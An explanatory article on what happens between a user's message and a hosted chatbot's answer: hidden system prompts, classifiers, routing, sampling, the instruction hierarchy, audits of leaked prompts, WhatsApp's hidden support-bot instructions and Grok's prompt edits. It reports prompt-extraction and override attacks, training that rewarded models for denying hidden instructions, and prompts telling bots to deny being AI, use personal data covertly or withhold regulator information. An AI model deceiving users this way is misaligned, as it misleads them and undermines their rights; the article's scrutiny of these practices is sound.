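# Hidden system prompts, safety filtering, watermarking and profiling in hosted chatbots: how they change what a user receives

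## What happens between a user's message and the answer on the screen?

A hosted chatbot is a program that runs on a company's computers and answers messages typed into an app or website. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known; others include Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. Each uses a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training on a large amount of text sets these numbers, and a later stage, post-training, adjusts them so that the model answers questions and declines some requests. The company that runs the model is the provider. Other companies, called deployers, use a provider's model to build their own products, such as a help desk for a pharmacy chain.

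In a hosted chatbot, other software prepares the model's input and handles its output, mostly out of the user's sight. Suppose someone types, "Which painkiller can I take with this medicine?" The sequence described below is a composite, because providers differ in which steps they use and in what order, and they publish only some of the details.

### Before the model runs

Nobody could answer the question on its own, because it doesn't say which medicine "this medicine" is. The app therefore also sends the model the earlier part of the conversation. It may add account data (language, country, age group) and items from memory, a feature that carries information from earlier conversations into later ones. A stored note that the user takes warfarin, a blood thinner, should change the answer, because several common painkillers raise the risk of bleeding when taken with it. The provider decides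 what to store and which notes to retrieve. A settings page may list the saved notes, but it doesn't necessarily show which ones the app included in this request.

When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model, the software cuts it, keeping the newest and most relevant parts. The user may not be aware of the cut, according to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave. If a user named a medicine an hour ago, the model could answer without having that name in its input.

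The provider places a system prompt before the conversation, containing written instructions that the user normally does not see. One line might direct the model to refer every question about drug interactions to a pharmacist. The provider can change that line without retraining the model. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) traces edits that xAI made to a Grok system prompt on 9, 12 and 15 July 2025. Outsiders can follow those edits because xAI publishes the prompt. Most providers keep theirs confidential, and some also instruct the model not to reveal it.

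Next, a safety classifier, a separate model, may score the request for risk. A question about painkillers will usually look harmless, but the classifier might flag it as a sign of self-harm if certain other words appear around it. A high score can lead the system to block the message or send it to a different model. The user sees a block, but nothing on the screen shows whether the provider has lowered the threshold since last week.

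A router may then choose which model answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on live signals, including when users switched models, so the same question could go to a different model a month later. After a user reached a usage limit, a mini version of each model took over. The provider also decides whether the screen shows the name of the model that answered.

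### How the model picks its words

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given all the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and then the model computes again. A 200-word answer takes several hundred of these rounds.

In an invented example with a vocabulary of three words, the answer so far reads "The usual choice is", and the model gives *paracetamol* a probability of 0.6, *ibuprofen* 0.3 and *aspirin* 0.1. Sampling means choosing at random in those proportions. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and prints *paracetamol* if it is below 0.6, *ibuprofen* if it is from 0.6 to 0.9, and *aspirin* if it is higher. Over many repetitions, about one answer in ten names aspirin, even though nobody has changed anything between them.

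The provider can alter this step by changing the probabilities or by changing how a token is drawn from them. The probabilities depend on the model and all the text that precedes the answer, including the system prompt. The pharmacist instruction, for example, might push all three drug names close to zero and make a referral more likely. A common setting called temperature, *T*, affects the draw. It raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With *T* = 0.5, the toy numbers become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01 before rescaling and about 78%, 20% and 2% after it, so the most likely name is chosen more often and aspirin is rarely chosen. The provider can also use the choice of tokens to add a text watermark, a statistical pattern that the holder of a secret key can detect later. The user sees only the chosen words, not the probabilities.

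Some models generate a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI withholds this text from users and developers, except perhaps as a summary. The company says it does this because the text may contain material that breaks its rules and because competitors could benefit from it.

### After the model has run

A classifier can score the answer during or after generation, and the provider can stop the answer or replace it with a standard message. A separate system may select an advertisement to show with the answer. In a sponsored response, by contrast, payment affects the wording or the recommendation itself. The user can see a labelled advertisement but not why the system chose it.

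Finally, the provider logs the exchange. The user's chat history shows the messages but normally not the classifier's scores or the router's decision. The log can also affect later answers by supplying new memory notes and training material. OpenAI lists information that users provide or generate among the sources of GPT-5's training data.

### Whose instructions prevail

The software sends the model all the assembled text as a single sequence of tokens. Markers separate the system prompt from the user's message, but they don't by themselves determine how the model treats each one. The model has to learn in training what to do when the two conflict.

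Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first set out such an order in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. The OpenAI researchers argued that models often gave the system prompt no more weight than text from users or strangers' web pages, so an attacker could override a product's instructions by typing new ones. They proposed that system messages should take priority over user messages, and user messages over third-party content such as search results. The model should still follow a lower-priority instruction if it is consistent with the higher ones. If the system prompt sets up a car-sales bot, for example, the model should obey a user who asks it to speak Spanish but ignore one who demands a car for a dollar. It should also not answer harmless requests unrelated to its task, such as a request to explain the Navier–Stokes equation.

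The researchers used two kinds of examples to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo this ranking of instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level one. Resistance to attempts at extracting the system prompt rose by 63%, but the model also refused some harmless requests. In one training example, a user asks what the very first message of the chat contains, and the model learns to reply that the user's own message is the first. The model was still supposed to answer ordinary questions about its setup, such as whether it had a browser. But the training rewarded a false statement about the existence of hidden instructions, so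 a chatbot's own account of its system prompt is weak evidence.

The Model Spec, first published in May 2024, turned the idea into a public rulebook. In its February 2025 version OpenAI (2025) called the top level "Platform". By October 2025 the company had split off a system level from the fixed rules, so that it could vary some rules by product and by the user's age. The order then ran as follows:

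- Root: fixed rules that no message can override.
- System: rules that only OpenAI can set or change.
- Developer: instructions from the company or person who builds on the API, the programming interface through which software reaches the model.
- User: the user's requests, and defaults that only an explicit instruction can switch off.
- Guideline: defaults that yield to context. A request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the one against swearing.

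Web pages, tool results and quoted text have no authority at all unless a higher instruction grants them some.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The chain of command, OpenAI's term for the order of authority, no longer has its own chapter and now comes under faithfulness to human intent, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the old and new texts. The chain still has five levels, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, also judges the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

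The new version puts more weight on context. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announces it, OpenAI argues that models must go beyond the specific instructions they receive and understand intentions. A new section covers the use of memories and past conversations for that purpose. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model should distinguish what a user has said from what it has inferred, and should make no unsupported claims about what the system has stored or deleted. It also should not slant an answer towards what it thinks the user wants to hear, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). These rules matter more as answers draw more on memory.

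Objectivity and truthfulness are user-level defaults, and OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that requiring an explicit instruction to change them keeps any shift "transparent and legible". This protects users less when the instruction comes from a deployer, because the deployer's customers do not normally see it. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, including ChatGPT. It encourages, but does not require, developers on its API to follow its principles for consumer products.

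How reliably do models keep to the order? Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it precisely enough to test. Let *B*₀ be all possible answers, and let *C*ᵢ be the answers that satisfy the instructions at level *i*, counting down from the top. Then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if that overlap contains anything, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if it is empty.

Each level of instruction narrows the set of possible answers, unless no answer can satisfy both it and the levels above it, in which case the chatbot ignores it. If the system prompt forbids doses, a user's request for French limits the chatbot to French answers without doses, but it ignores a request for the exact dose because no answer could satisfy both instructions.

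Across 16 benchmarks, GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-priority instruction in 84.1% of cases on average, and in 94.1% after special training. Against people who adapted their attacks as they went, the rate was 63.8% before training and 88.2% after. Where system and developer messages conflicted, it was 86% both before and after. Many of these tests are deliberate attacks, so they overstate how often the model fails to follow this order of priority in ordinary use. Still, they show that a system prompt strongly influences the model but doesn't guarantee that it will comply.

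Other models vary more in how they handle conflicts between the system prompt and the user. *How Language Models Choose Sides*, an August 2026 study of eight models, found that some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and some favoured neither. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user. The study tested only conflicts over formatting, wording and style, so the result may not carry over to safety rules.

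### App, API and a model on one's own machine

Using a language model without the consumer app removes some of the steps between message and answer. A developer can call the model through an API, and anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run it at home.

| Step | Consumer app | API | Open-weight model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account data and memory | Provider can add them | Developer chooses what to send | User chooses what to enter |
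| System prompt | Provider writes it | Developer writes instructions; provider may add its own | User can read, change or delete it |
| Safety classifiers | Provider can run them | Provider can run them | None, unless the user installs one |
| Router | Provider can choose the model | Developer normally names the model | None |
| Sampling | Provider controls it | Provider controls it; developer may get some settings | User controls it |
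| Advertisements | Provider can add them | None in the usual service; a deployer can add its own | None, unless the software adds them |
| Logs | Provider can keep them | Provider and deployer can each keep them | They stay on the machine, unless the software sends them out |
| Behaviour trained into the weights | Stays | Stays | Stays |

OpenAI reserves the right to insert system messages into API requests and notes that developers may not know that these messages exist or what they contain. When someone uses a product that a developer has built on the API, both the developer and OpenAI can add instructions and keep records.

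The last row of the table limits what someone can prove with a local model. Refusals, a cautious tone and flattery can come from training, in which case they remain in the downloaded model. Training may also affect outputs more than the system prompt does. When GPT-4o became excessively flattering in 2025, OpenAI withdrew the new version and edited the system prompt of the remaining one. It later wrote in the GPT-5 system card that system prompts have "a more limited impact" on outputs than changes in post-training. Running a model at home therefore avoids the provider's interventions after training but not the effects of training itself, though a person who has the weights can study those effects or try to train them away.

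### Three degrees of disclosure

A provider can announce a practice in general, show it when it happens, do both, or do neither. The GPT-5 system card states that a mini model takes over after a usage limit, but the person with the painkiller question would still need a notice on the screen to know that the mini model had written this answer.

OpenAI offers the Model Spec, a general document, as the main source of transparency about ChatGPT's behaviour, and promises further disclosure when it adapts that behaviour significantly, for example through system messages. The Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, usually up to three months ahead of what they do now. It covers the model rather than the whole product, so memory, monitoring and policy enforcement lie partly outside it.

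Disclosure is more useful to the person asking when it appears at the moment of use. A label on an advertisement, a line naming the substitute model or a refusal that specifies what was left out gives the user a reason to rephrase the question or look elsewhere, for example by calling a pharmacist. A vague answer without such a notice gives the user no reason to do either. Undisclosed degradation occurs when the provider's intervention makes an answer worse and nothing on the screen indicates it.

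Providers could do this because they control the path between the message and the answer. A single user can hardly find out whether they do by comparing answers with a friend. In the three-word example, two draws from an untouched system agree with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so the two friends would read different drug names more than half the time by chance alone.

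## What do hidden system prompts tell chatbots to do?

A system prompt is written in ordinary language, so anyone who obtains a copy can read it and learn more about the hidden instructions than they would by comparing answers with a friend. Some providers publish their prompts. Many more are public because people got chatbots to repeat them and posted the results on GitHub, a website where programmers share files. By July 2025, the most popular of these collections had been starred, or bookmarked, about 65,900 times.

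### Seven kinds of instruction

Neumann and colleagues sorted the contents of 1,309 prompts, gathered from official sources and from collections of this kind, into seven topics. A prompt may set out the chatbot's role, its abilities, its writing style, its safety and legal limits, its tools and technical setting, the values behind its answers, and the standard those answers should meet. The researchers first read 41 of the prompts line by line, choosing ones that a company had released or that they could check against open-source code. They then used a language-model tool to draw 240 candidate themes from the whole set, and sorted these by hand into the seven topics.

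Much of this is routine. A model's weights contain no clock, for example, so something in the input has to supply today's date.

Most of the prompts in the collection, 1,107 of them, belong to custom versions of ChatGPT and similar bots, each set up for a single job such as teaching German to beginners. Another 202 belong to general chatbots, configurable tools and templates. All seven topics turned up in both groups, but in different proportions. Instructions about the chatbot's role made up over 40% of the passages in single-purpose prompts and over 25% in the general ones. Technical instructions appeared in over 40% of the general prompts and a little over 20% of the single-purpose ones.

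Even a routine-looking line in a system prompt can matter to a particular user. Anthropic's prompt for Claude once allowed creative writing with sexual or violent themes, within limits. Neumann and colleagues note that within months the company had replaced this with a ban on graphic sexual or violent creative writing. A novelist halfway through a crime story could have found the chatbot stricter, with no sign of what had changed.

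### Whose interests the instructions serve

A list of topics doesn't show whether a rule about tone or tools helps the user or works against them. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two in *AISPA* (Artificial Intelligence System Prompt Assurance), an audit of prompts from 88 commercial products: 37 general chatbots, 25 coding assistants, 12 specialised applications, nine autonomous agents and five search or research tools. They took the prompts from six GitHub collections of leaked or published prompts and did not extract any themselves.

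The audit judges each instruction on eight dimensions, which the researchers tie to articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (privacy, for instance, to Article 12):

- Identity transparency: whether the chatbot should disclose that it is an AI.
- Truthfulness: whether it should avoid invention and admit uncertainty.
- Privacy: whether it should limit its use of personal data and be open about it.
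- Action safety: whether it should check before running a command or changing a file.
- User agency: whether it should leave decisions to the user and avoid manipulation.
- Unsafe requests: whether it should refuse harmful or illegal ones.
- Harm prevention: whether it should avoid dangerous advice and direct people in trouble to help.
- Fairness: whether it should avoid discrimination and partisan distortion.

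Auditors label short passages, usually one sentence each. They skip any passage that only makes the product work, such as an instruction to save the user's preferences with a memory tool. If the same sentence also forbids the tool from ever storing sensitive information, they label that clause. Each label is either protective (+1) or problematic (−1), and one passage can receive labels on several dimensions.

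Labeling took three rounds. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first read every prompt once for each dimension and proposed labels, with instructions to include doubtful cases. Six trained annotators then removed proposals the text did not support and added passages the model had missed. Finally, three experts settled the labels, keeping a problematic label only if all three agreed. The researchers set this stricter rule because a wrong accusation could damage a product's reputation.

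Some hidden instructions are protective, such as "NEVER lie or make things up" and "Safety rules always take precedence over user requests." Another tells the chatbot to warn people that others will be able to see the data they share. Other instructions are problematic, such as "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant." One product's prompt tells the chatbot to use the user's personal information subtly, without explaining or revealing that it is doing so. Another prompt tells the model to skip any command that makes no sense and not to mention that it did.

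Of the 88 products, 87 (98.9%) had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 (about 24%) had one on every dimension, and 14 of those were general chatbots. Thirty-four products had at least one problematic instruction, or 38.6%, which Lin and colleagues round to 40%. Problematic instructions were rare, with 74 labels compared with 2,346 for protective ones. Lin and colleagues give the size of the audit as 3,249 instructions in the abstract, but they count 2,420 labels on 1,818 passages when describing the data. They do not explain the difference.

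The 40% figure covers instructions that vary widely in seriousness. Problems with user agency were the most common, affecting 18.2% of products, often because a coding assistant or autonomous agent was told to carry out its plan without asking for confirmation. This takes control away from the user, but some programmers would want it, and it is much less serious than a chatbot denying that it is a machine.

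Lin and colleagues set aside another 29 passages, from 15 products, as too ambiguous to label. One of them reads "Never end or suggest ending the conversation." Others encourage the chatbot to imitate a human, let users override its defaults, or loosen its content rules for political or commercial reasons. The maker of a companion app might defend the instruction to keep talking as good company, while a critic would see it as a way to keep lonely people from leaving.

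The companies' prompts differ widely. Anthropic's averaged 62.3 protective labels and 0.1 problematic ones per product. Venice, which sells a chatbot with few restrictions, averaged 2.0 protective labels and 3.0 problematic ones, and was the only company with more problematic labels than protective ones. The number of protective labels rose over successive versions of the three chatbots that the researchers followed most closely, from 26 to 81 for Claude, from 25 to 83 for OpenAI's GPT models and from 5 to 21 for Grok.

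Counts like these partly reflect prompt length. Between 2024 and the end of 2025, the average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters to more than 30,000, while protective labels rose from 15.0 to 38.4 per product. Labels per thousand characters therefore fell from roughly 1.7 to 1.3. A short prompt may also leave a matter to the model's training, so a chatbot with no instruction about unsafe requests may still refuse them.

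The share of products with a problematic instruction fell from 67% in the first quarter of 2025 to 19% in the third, then rose to 29% in the fourth. This is weak evidence of progress because it rests on 84 products spread over five periods. With about 17 products in each period, a single product can move the figure by some six percentage points. The researchers also count versions of the same chatbot as separate products, so the 37 general chatbots come from only 13 brands. The 40% is therefore a share of prompts written over two years, some of them long since replaced, not of products now on the market.

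How genuine are the prompts? The people who run the collections told Lin and colleagues that they repeat an extraction in separate chats to make sure the model isn't inventing the text. The researchers also looked for each prompt in the other five collections and measured the overlap as

overlap = 2 × matching characters / (length of one copy + length of the other),

which is 1 for identical copies and 0 for copies with nothing in common. They found a second copy for 50 of the 88. Only 22 overlapped by more than 70%, and GPT-5's overlapped by just 26.1%. Different dates and different treatment of tool instructions can explain low scores, as the researchers point out, but the test firmly supports only about a quarter of the sample. Leaks also favour products whose prompts are easy to extract.

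Claude made the first pass at coding the prompts, the form it received named the company behind each one, and Claude's own maker, Anthropic, ranked first. Lin and colleagues do not list this possible source of bias among their limitations. Human reviewers could correct the model in both directions, and Anthropic's lead is too large for a slight bias to explain. Still, a repeat of the audit should hide the company names and use models from several companies. The human agreement score, 0.933, comes from a trial on only 20 passages, after which each annotator worked alone on a share of the prompts.

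### WhatsApp's support chatbot

In October 2026, a set of AI instructions became public without anyone having to extract them from a chatbot. Redact, a company whose software deletes people's old posts and messages in bulk, found them in the code of WhatsApp's help pages, in text that never appeared on the screen. Dan Saltman, Redact's founder, dates the discovery to 8 October in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026). The company then read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and found 102 hidden blocks of text on 80 of them. According to Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*, the blocks sat near a page element called HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude (LLM stands for "large language model").

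Most of the blocks were harmless. They cleared up words that people confuse, sent a question to the right page or described paid plans. A few of the blocks protected users, including one that told the chatbot not to suggest entering a false age.

The block on the account-deletion page was different. WhatsApp lets people delete an account only from inside the app, on their main phone and with a working number. Someone who has lost the phone has to wait for WhatsApp to delete the account for inactivity, generally after 120 days, or 365 days in the United States. The visible page explained this, and the hidden text repeated it for the chatbot and added: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." It also barred the chatbot from suggesting that WhatsApp could delete the account manually or that the user could try another phone with an active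 number.

Another set of instructions, on the page about reporting and blocking, applied once a user mentioned lawyers, lawsuits or courts. From then on, the chatbot was not to quote WhatsApp's terms or privacy policy, discuss the company's liability or cite data protection laws such as the European Union's GDPR, "including when a user raises them directly". It was to refer the user to a qualified legal professional instead.

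WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe includes the information that the deletion note withheld. According to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026), the policy states that users may complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission or another competent authority, and may ask for their data to be erased. Both rights come from the GDPR and apply regardless of what a chatbot says. But a person locked out of an account is more likely to ask the support chatbot than to read the privacy policy.

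Redact has a commercial interest in stories about how hard it is to delete data, but there is independent evidence that the text existed. The Internet Archive, a public library of old web pages, holds a copy of the deletion page from 9 October with the instructions and one from 18 October without them. The technology magazine WIRED covered the findings on 19 October. Its journalists checked the archived code from 9 October and found the instructions there, according to InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on the magazine's article.

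WhatsApp confirmed to WIRED that the blocks were instructions for its support chatbot and said they appeared in the pages because of a bug, since fixed. A spokesperson, Joshua Breckman, said the company wants its support chatbots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". That reasonably explains the block about lawyers, since a support chatbot that interprets liability could mislead a user and bind the company. It explains the deletion note much less well, because the user there has raised no legal question and, as Cornelißen (2026) argues in *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen*, mentioning that a regulator exists is not legal advice.

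Redact read the instructions but did not test the chatbot, so their effect on users is unknown. Nobody has shown that the chatbot ever withheld the regulator's name from a person who needed it. The bug explains how outsiders saw the text, but not why WhatsApp wrote it. The web page has been repaired, but the chatbot may still receive the same instructions by another route.

The case also suggests that hidden instructions can come from outside a chatbot's main system prompt. WhatsApp attached these instructions to individual help articles, apparently so that the chatbot would receive them along with the articles. A company could publish its main system prompt in full and still steer answers this way.

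### Which prompts providers publish

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps in August 2024, as dated entries in its release notes. xAI followed in May 2025, after blaming an unauthorised edit for a run of off-topic political answers from Grok. It posts its prompts on GitHub, which records every change to them. Neumann and colleagues describe Anthropic and xAI as the most prominent developers to publish their prompts. Microsoft publishes templates, but these are advice for companies that build on its services, not the text behind its own chatbot.

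A published prompt can be incomplete. Anthropic's release notes cover its apps but not the API, and in 2025 they left out the instructions for tools such as web search, which can be long. Lin and colleagues worked with a 102,000-character copy of the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, while another collection had a 237,000-character version that included the full technical descriptions of its tools. The nine official Anthropic prompts that Neumann and colleagues had collected by July 2025 averaged 11,714 characters. Those were for earlier models, and prompts have grown, so the difference in length doesn't measure how much Anthropic withholds. Still, it shows that readers need to know which parts a published prompt includes.

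Few others have gone as far. In July 2026, Lin and colleagues wrote that system prompts were still rarely disclosed to the public or to regulators. OpenAI's published Model Spec is not the text that ChatGPT receives. Neumann and colleagues cite Microsoft workshop material that gives developers a ready-made refusal for when users ask a chatbot to reveal its prompt. In it, the chatbot describes its rules as "confidential and permanent".

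In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison reported that GPT-5 appeared to receive a hidden prompt from OpenAI even when developers used it through the API, where they write their own prompts. The best evidence was that the model could give the current date when the developer had not supplied it, so something else in the input must have. The text that people got the model to recite also discouraged heavy formatting, because software might have to process the output, and included a number for how wordy the answer should be.

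None of these instructions looks sinister, and a model reciting its prompt can make parts of it up. But an instruction about wordiness affects every answer, and a developer who has left the system prompt empty would naturally attribute the effect to the model itself. OpenAI warns in general terms that it may insert messages into API requests, but the warning does not include their wording or a way to compare answers with and without them.

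### The argument over secrecy

Companies keep system prompts secret for two main reasons. Someone who knows the exact wording of a safety rule can look for a request that gets around it, and a rival can copy instructions that took months of testing to write. Lin and colleagues, who want far more scrutiny of prompts, accept that both reasons are partly legitimate.

Keeping a system prompt secret protects it only partly. Determined attackers can extract the prompt or download someone else's copy, while ordinary users don't know what it says. Leaked copies are often old or partial, though, so an attacker working from one knows less than the company does. Cornelißen advises developers to write only instructions that they would be willing to see on a front page. Anthropic and xAI have shown that a provider can publish a main prompt and stay in business, but they also choose what to leave out.

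Whether a company should keep an instruction secret depends largely on what the instruction does. Companies have a reason to withhold the wording of a safeguard against, say, weapons advice, because people could misuse it, and to withhold elaborate tool instructions, because competitors could copy them. Neither reason justifies hiding an order to keep quiet about a regulator or to conceal that an answer draws on the user's personal data. Disclosing such an order would not help attackers and would help competitors very little. The company would mainly risk embarrassment. Users have the strongest claim to know about these instructions because they change what a person can find out or decide.

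Users seem to see reasons both for and against openness about system prompts. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 English-speaking people after showing them extracts from real prompts. More than 90% accepted at least one of eight general arguments against openness, but 89% still wanted some transparency. Security risks persuaded 73%, misuse 57%, and the worry that opponents would use a prompt to accuse a company of political bias 40%. Participants had least sympathy for protecting a company from legal liability or damage to its brand.

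Lin and colleagues overstate the survey's result when they cite it as evidence that nearly 90% of users "demand" greater transparency. Their figure combines 68% who definitely wanted some with 21% who said it depended on the situation. Several in the second group cared about transparency for medical, legal or financial questions but not for everyday ones. The sample was also small and well informed. 43% already knew that system prompts existed, 45% had suspected it, and 44% used AI at least daily. Saying yes to transparency in a questionnaire also takes little effort, so the answers don't show how many people would open a prompt of 100,000 characters.

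The participants' more detailed answers suggest that they wanted less than full publication everywhere. When asked what they would like to see, they chose the complete prompt in 27% of responses and a summary in 23%. They most often wanted to see this information at first use, when the system is updated and whenever they open the settings. Most people (79%) wanted some influence over the instructions, but only 8% wanted to edit them freely. Some worried that their changes would make the answers worse or switch off a safeguard. Participants were most comfortable with safety rules and least comfortable with instructions that give the chatbot a role to play.

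Neumann and colleagues propose short summaries with the full text behind them. They also want companies to log what changed in a prompt, when, why and who authorised it, though they leave open how much of that log outsiders should see. A summary would suit most users, but the company would write it and could easily leave out a line like WhatsApp's. Lin and colleagues propose that independent auditors read the complete prompt in confidence before release and publish only whether it passed. This would address the worries about attackers and rivals, and it resembles the disclosure to officials that a few governments have begun to require of vendors. But an audit before release can go out of date quickly. If an auditor had approved Grok's prompt on 8 July 2025, xAI would have changed it a day later, in the first of three rounds of edits that week.

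## How much does a change of system prompt change the answers?

When the dates of edits to a system prompt are known, researchers can compare the chatbot's answers before and after each edit. Grok is the best chatbot for this because xAI edited its instructions repeatedly in 2025 and it answers people publicly on the social network X, where anyone can save its replies. A change in answers after an edit doesn't prove that the edit caused it, because the company may have retrained the model or changed its search tools in the same week. The evidence is much stronger if the old answers return once the company removes the edit.

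### Three Grok incidents

In February 2025, users found that Grok no longer named Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI had added an instruction about sources that accused the two men of spreading it. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI blamed the edit on a former OpenAI employee. The company soon removed the instruction.

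Grok's replies to the same questions stayed softer, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). In tests that April, Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects retraining or some adjustment of the output probabilities, but different search results could also be the cause. The instruction probably blocked the answers at first, but it can't explain what Grok wrote two months later.

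At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. For a few hours that day, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in answer to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes one from a baseball podcast that wanted a player's statistics. xAI reversed the edit, which it said was unauthorised and had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The edit had bypassed the company's review of prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

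The sudden start, the irrelevance of the questions and the company's admission leave little doubt that the edit caused these answers. Its exact wording is less certain, because xAI's statement does not quote it and the version that circulated comes from Grok's own output. That version included an instruction to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives". On 15 May an answer from Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder thinks the same instruction may have affected this answer too, but xAI did not confirm a link.

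The wording of xAI's July instructions to Grok was public, but their effect on its answers is harder to establish. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, according to PolitiFact. On 8 July, Fortune (2025) reported that Grok had told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". In the same week, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised, and Neumann and colleagues date its removal of the line about politically incorrect claims to 9 July, less than a week after xAI added it.

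Willison first guessed that the published lines caused the problem. In its post-mortem, xAI blamed different text, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", a line that does not appear in the published history of its prompts. xAI also restored a similar permission to be politically incorrect on 12 July, which suggests that it did not regard the published line as the main cause.

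Ian Bicking, in a comment Willison quotes, also argued that other companies' models do not turn to Nazism after a small edit to their prompts. He concluded that even if the edit triggered Grok's behaviour, xAI's approach to safety must have left the model unusually susceptible to such changes.

The New York Times came closer to an experiment when it put 41 political questions to Grok through the API, under system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics" under the 16 May prompt. Under the July prompt that asked for politically incorrect answers, it associated the left with more violent incidents.

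By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the Times article quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Of the 41 questions, that is at least 21 to the right and about 14 to the left, so the net movement could be as small as about seven. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave more neutral answers. The prompt therefore probably produced much of the slant, but xAI could not control the slant precisely.

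### Experiments that change only the prompt

Some of Grok's answers might have changed after any edit, regardless of its content. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) changed only the date in the system prompt. They asked nine open-weight models the same questions for every date in 2024, using deterministic sampling to rule out chance variation. They also checked that the correct answers to the multiple-choice questions did not depend on the date.

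Accuracy on these questions differed by 2.5 percentage points on average between a model's best and worst dates. On school mathematics problems, where the models wrote out their reasoning, it differed by 7.8 points on average and by 14.4 for the most affected model. A different date can change one of the first tokens, and the answers can then diverge further as they get longer.

These figures compare the extremes of a whole year and overstate the effect of a typical change of date. For Llama 3.1 8B on a general-knowledge exam, the standard deviation across dates was only 0.78% of average accuracy, the same as across six wordings of the system prompt. No date was consistently better than another. GPT-5.1, whose date OpenAI's servers supply, varied by up to four points over a week in December 2025, though repeat tests on the same day gave exactly the same score. A few changed answers after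 an edit are therefore weak evidence that the content of the edit mattered. A shift in one direction across many questions is better evidence.

Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, looked for such a shift when the same information moved from the user's message to the system prompt. They told six models from 2024 who the user was, for instance a socialist or a Christian, and had them write 200 words about each of 50 demographic groups. They did this for 50 user identities. A classifier then gave each description a score *s* for negative sentiment. For each described group *j*, the researchers took the difference between the highest and lowest scores across user identities *i*:

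*B*ⱼ = maxᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ − minᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ

They averaged this over the 50 groups and subtracted the average for user messages from the average for system prompts. A positive number means the descriptions varied more with the user's identity when that identity was in the system prompt.

| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |
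| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |

When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo". When the user's message gave the same identity, the model described centrists neutrally. In a second test, six models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants. Five of them departed further from their usual rankings when the identity was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

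The title attributes this effect to position, but the wording also differed. The system prompt told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message said only "I am" followed by the identity. That extra instruction encourages the model to take sides and may explain much of the gap. The measure also depends on the two most extreme of the 50 identities, so one odd description can raise it. A fairer test would use the same sentence in both places.

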